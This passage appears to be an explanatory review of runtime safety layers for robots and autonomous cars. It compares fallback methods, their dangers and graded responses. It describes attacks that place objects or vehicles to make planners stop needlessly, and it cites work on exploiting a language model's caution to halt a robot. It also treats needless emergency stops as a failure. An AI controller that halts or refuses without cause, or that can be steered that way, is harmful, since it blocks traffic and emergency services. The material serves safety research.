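In simulated work beside a person, a robot arm trained with only the fail-safe layer triggered it in 2.5% of steps. Replacement and projection each reduced this to about 0.25%, or from ten interventions to one in a 400-step attempt. Projection slightly reduced performance, while replacement did not. In the simpler navigation tasks, however, projection worked much better than replacement, because replacement's random sampling often failed to find a safe action.

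The 0.25% excludes actions the software had already changed, so the policy may still have proposed many unsafe ones. The method added little computing time on average, but replacing an action took much longer when the method could not find a safe one. In the navigation tasks, the safety layer received the exact positions of all obstacles, while the agent had only its own sensors. None of the tests included an attacker, and a policy trained on normal inputs may again propose unsafe actions when someone alters those inputs.

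### When the fallback creates a new danger

A needless emergency stop can cause a crash that gentler braking would avoid. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, one 20 metres behind the other, and both can brake at 8 m/s². If the front car brakes fully and the driver behind takes 1 second to react, the rear car needs a gap of 30 metres to avoid a collision. If the front car slows at only 3 m/s², the gap shrinks by 2.4 metres.

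Swerving can replace braking if there is space. On the test track, Pek and Althoff's BMW moved onto the shoulder to avoid a simulated vehicle that cut in. It also moved into the next lane to avoid a dummy pedestrian, accelerating sideways at 4.8 m/s². In another test, the team used a "malicious" planner that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side. The BMW accelerated towards a dummy car until the fail-safe trajectory took over and stopped it in front of the dummy. The BMW stayed safe in all 127 experiments, but these were simpler than real traffic.

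A stopped car can also become an obstacle. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen et al., 2022) mentions emergency stops on motorway exit ramps and cars that force others into the oncoming lane. It also describes a video of a Waymo car that was held up for more than 10 minutes by traffic cones that did not block the road. Remote operators tried to help twice but made the problem worse, and a recovery team had to come.

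Some fallbacks are not verified. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system that checks its recovery manoeuvres before starting them and brakes cautiously if none passes. This avoids the worst outcome, which is having no command, but the braking lacks the assurance of a verified trajectory and may not be safe.

Repeated switching between the planner and its backup is another danger, as Brüdigam and colleagues warn. If the command changes from accelerating at 2 m/s² to braking at 6 m/s² within 0.2 seconds, the acceleration changes at 40 m/s³, four times the limit in Pek and Althoff's tests. Other drivers may struggle to predict what the car will do next.

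An engineer can reduce this by having the checker return control at a larger gap than the one at which it intervenes. For example, it might intervene when the gap falls below 56.3 metres but return control only above 65 metres, which keeps the car on its backup for longer. The system in *AutoAgent0* instead normally finishes a recovery manoeuvre before considering the planner's proposals again, but it can break off if a new hazard appears or the manoeuvre stalls.

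### Making the car stop

Wan and colleagues searched for situations where a planner would stop or give up a manoeuvre without good reason. They tested three planners from the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware. The attacker could only add ordinary objects and road users that left the manoeuvre possible.

The search found nine flaws, with at least one in every planner. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. In some simulations, the car stopped permanently on an empty road because of objects that were entirely off the road. In another, it abandoned a necessary lane change because of a following car that was staying in its lane.

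Extra sensors would not solve this problem, since the objects are real and the car perceives them correctly. A collision check would not help either, because it would accept the stop. The planners followed programmed rules, so the number of flaws does not show how often learned planners would fail this way. Language models can also be vulnerable. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes attacks that exploit a model's caution to halt the robot it controls.

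A checker can add to the problem of forced stops. A nearby vehicle has a large reachable set even if its driver obeys every rule, so an attacker may be able to hold up a vehicle that uses a worst-case checker by driving near it, without falsifying any data. The attacker can also choose where to force the stop, such as outside a fire station, where it can block an ambulance. An average rate of needless stops does not reflect this, because it counts that stop the same as a merely annoying one on a quiet street.

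A progress test could at least detect that the car has no good reason to wait. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a check that rejects any command it predicts would leave the car unable to complete its journey. In simulations with faulty commands, this check improved the success rate by catching failures that conventional safety checks missed. The improvement depended on an effective recovery plan, because the car still needs a safe way forward after a command to stop is rejected.

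### Graded responses and second checks

The checker can request another plan before it stops the car. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) developed this idea from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, whose safety layer could respond only with a full stop. That made the car too cautious even when the learned software worked correctly. In the new design, the safety layer sends the planner a list of the limits its proposal broke and requests a new one. If the second proposal passes the same test, the car uses it; otherwise, the safety layer takes over.

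Retrying does not weaken the safety proof, because the car never follows an unchecked proposal, but it does take time. If planning takes 100 milliseconds, a car moving at 30 m/s travels 3 metres during a second attempt, which may also fail if the planner is under attack.

Bansal and colleagues also let the safety layer use lane positions from the learned software. Safety designs usually forbid this because an error in the learned software could then spread to the layer meant to catch it. The team sets conditions for using such data safely, based on whether an error in one function can lead to an error in another. Lane and obstacle detection can meet these conditions even if they use the same sensor. However, an attack on that sensor might cause errors in both, which would undermine the assumption that they fail separately.

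The response can also be milder than a stop. In the tests by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, 66 attempts by one robot policy failed. Only 14 of them included a moment when the robot had an estimated chance of at least 50% of succeeding by continuing normally. When the robot could also pause, release the object if necessary and move its hand away before continuing, the number rose to 34. In other conditions, the same recovery movement made success less likely.

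A car can slow down gently while it compares its sensors. Suppose the checker receives a single report of an obstacle at 30 m/s, and confirming it takes 1 second:

| Response | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| Brake at 8 m/s² immediately | 56 m |
| Brake at 3 m/s² for 1 second, then at 8 m/s² | 74 m |
| Keep the same speed for 1 second, then brake at 8 m/s² | 86 m |

If the report turns out to be false, the second response has slowed the car by only 3 m/s. But this response works only if the reported obstacle is at least 74 metres away. A false obstacle 60 metres ahead leaves too little room for the second check, so the car has to brake hard unless it can steer around the obstacle or has already ruled out the report.
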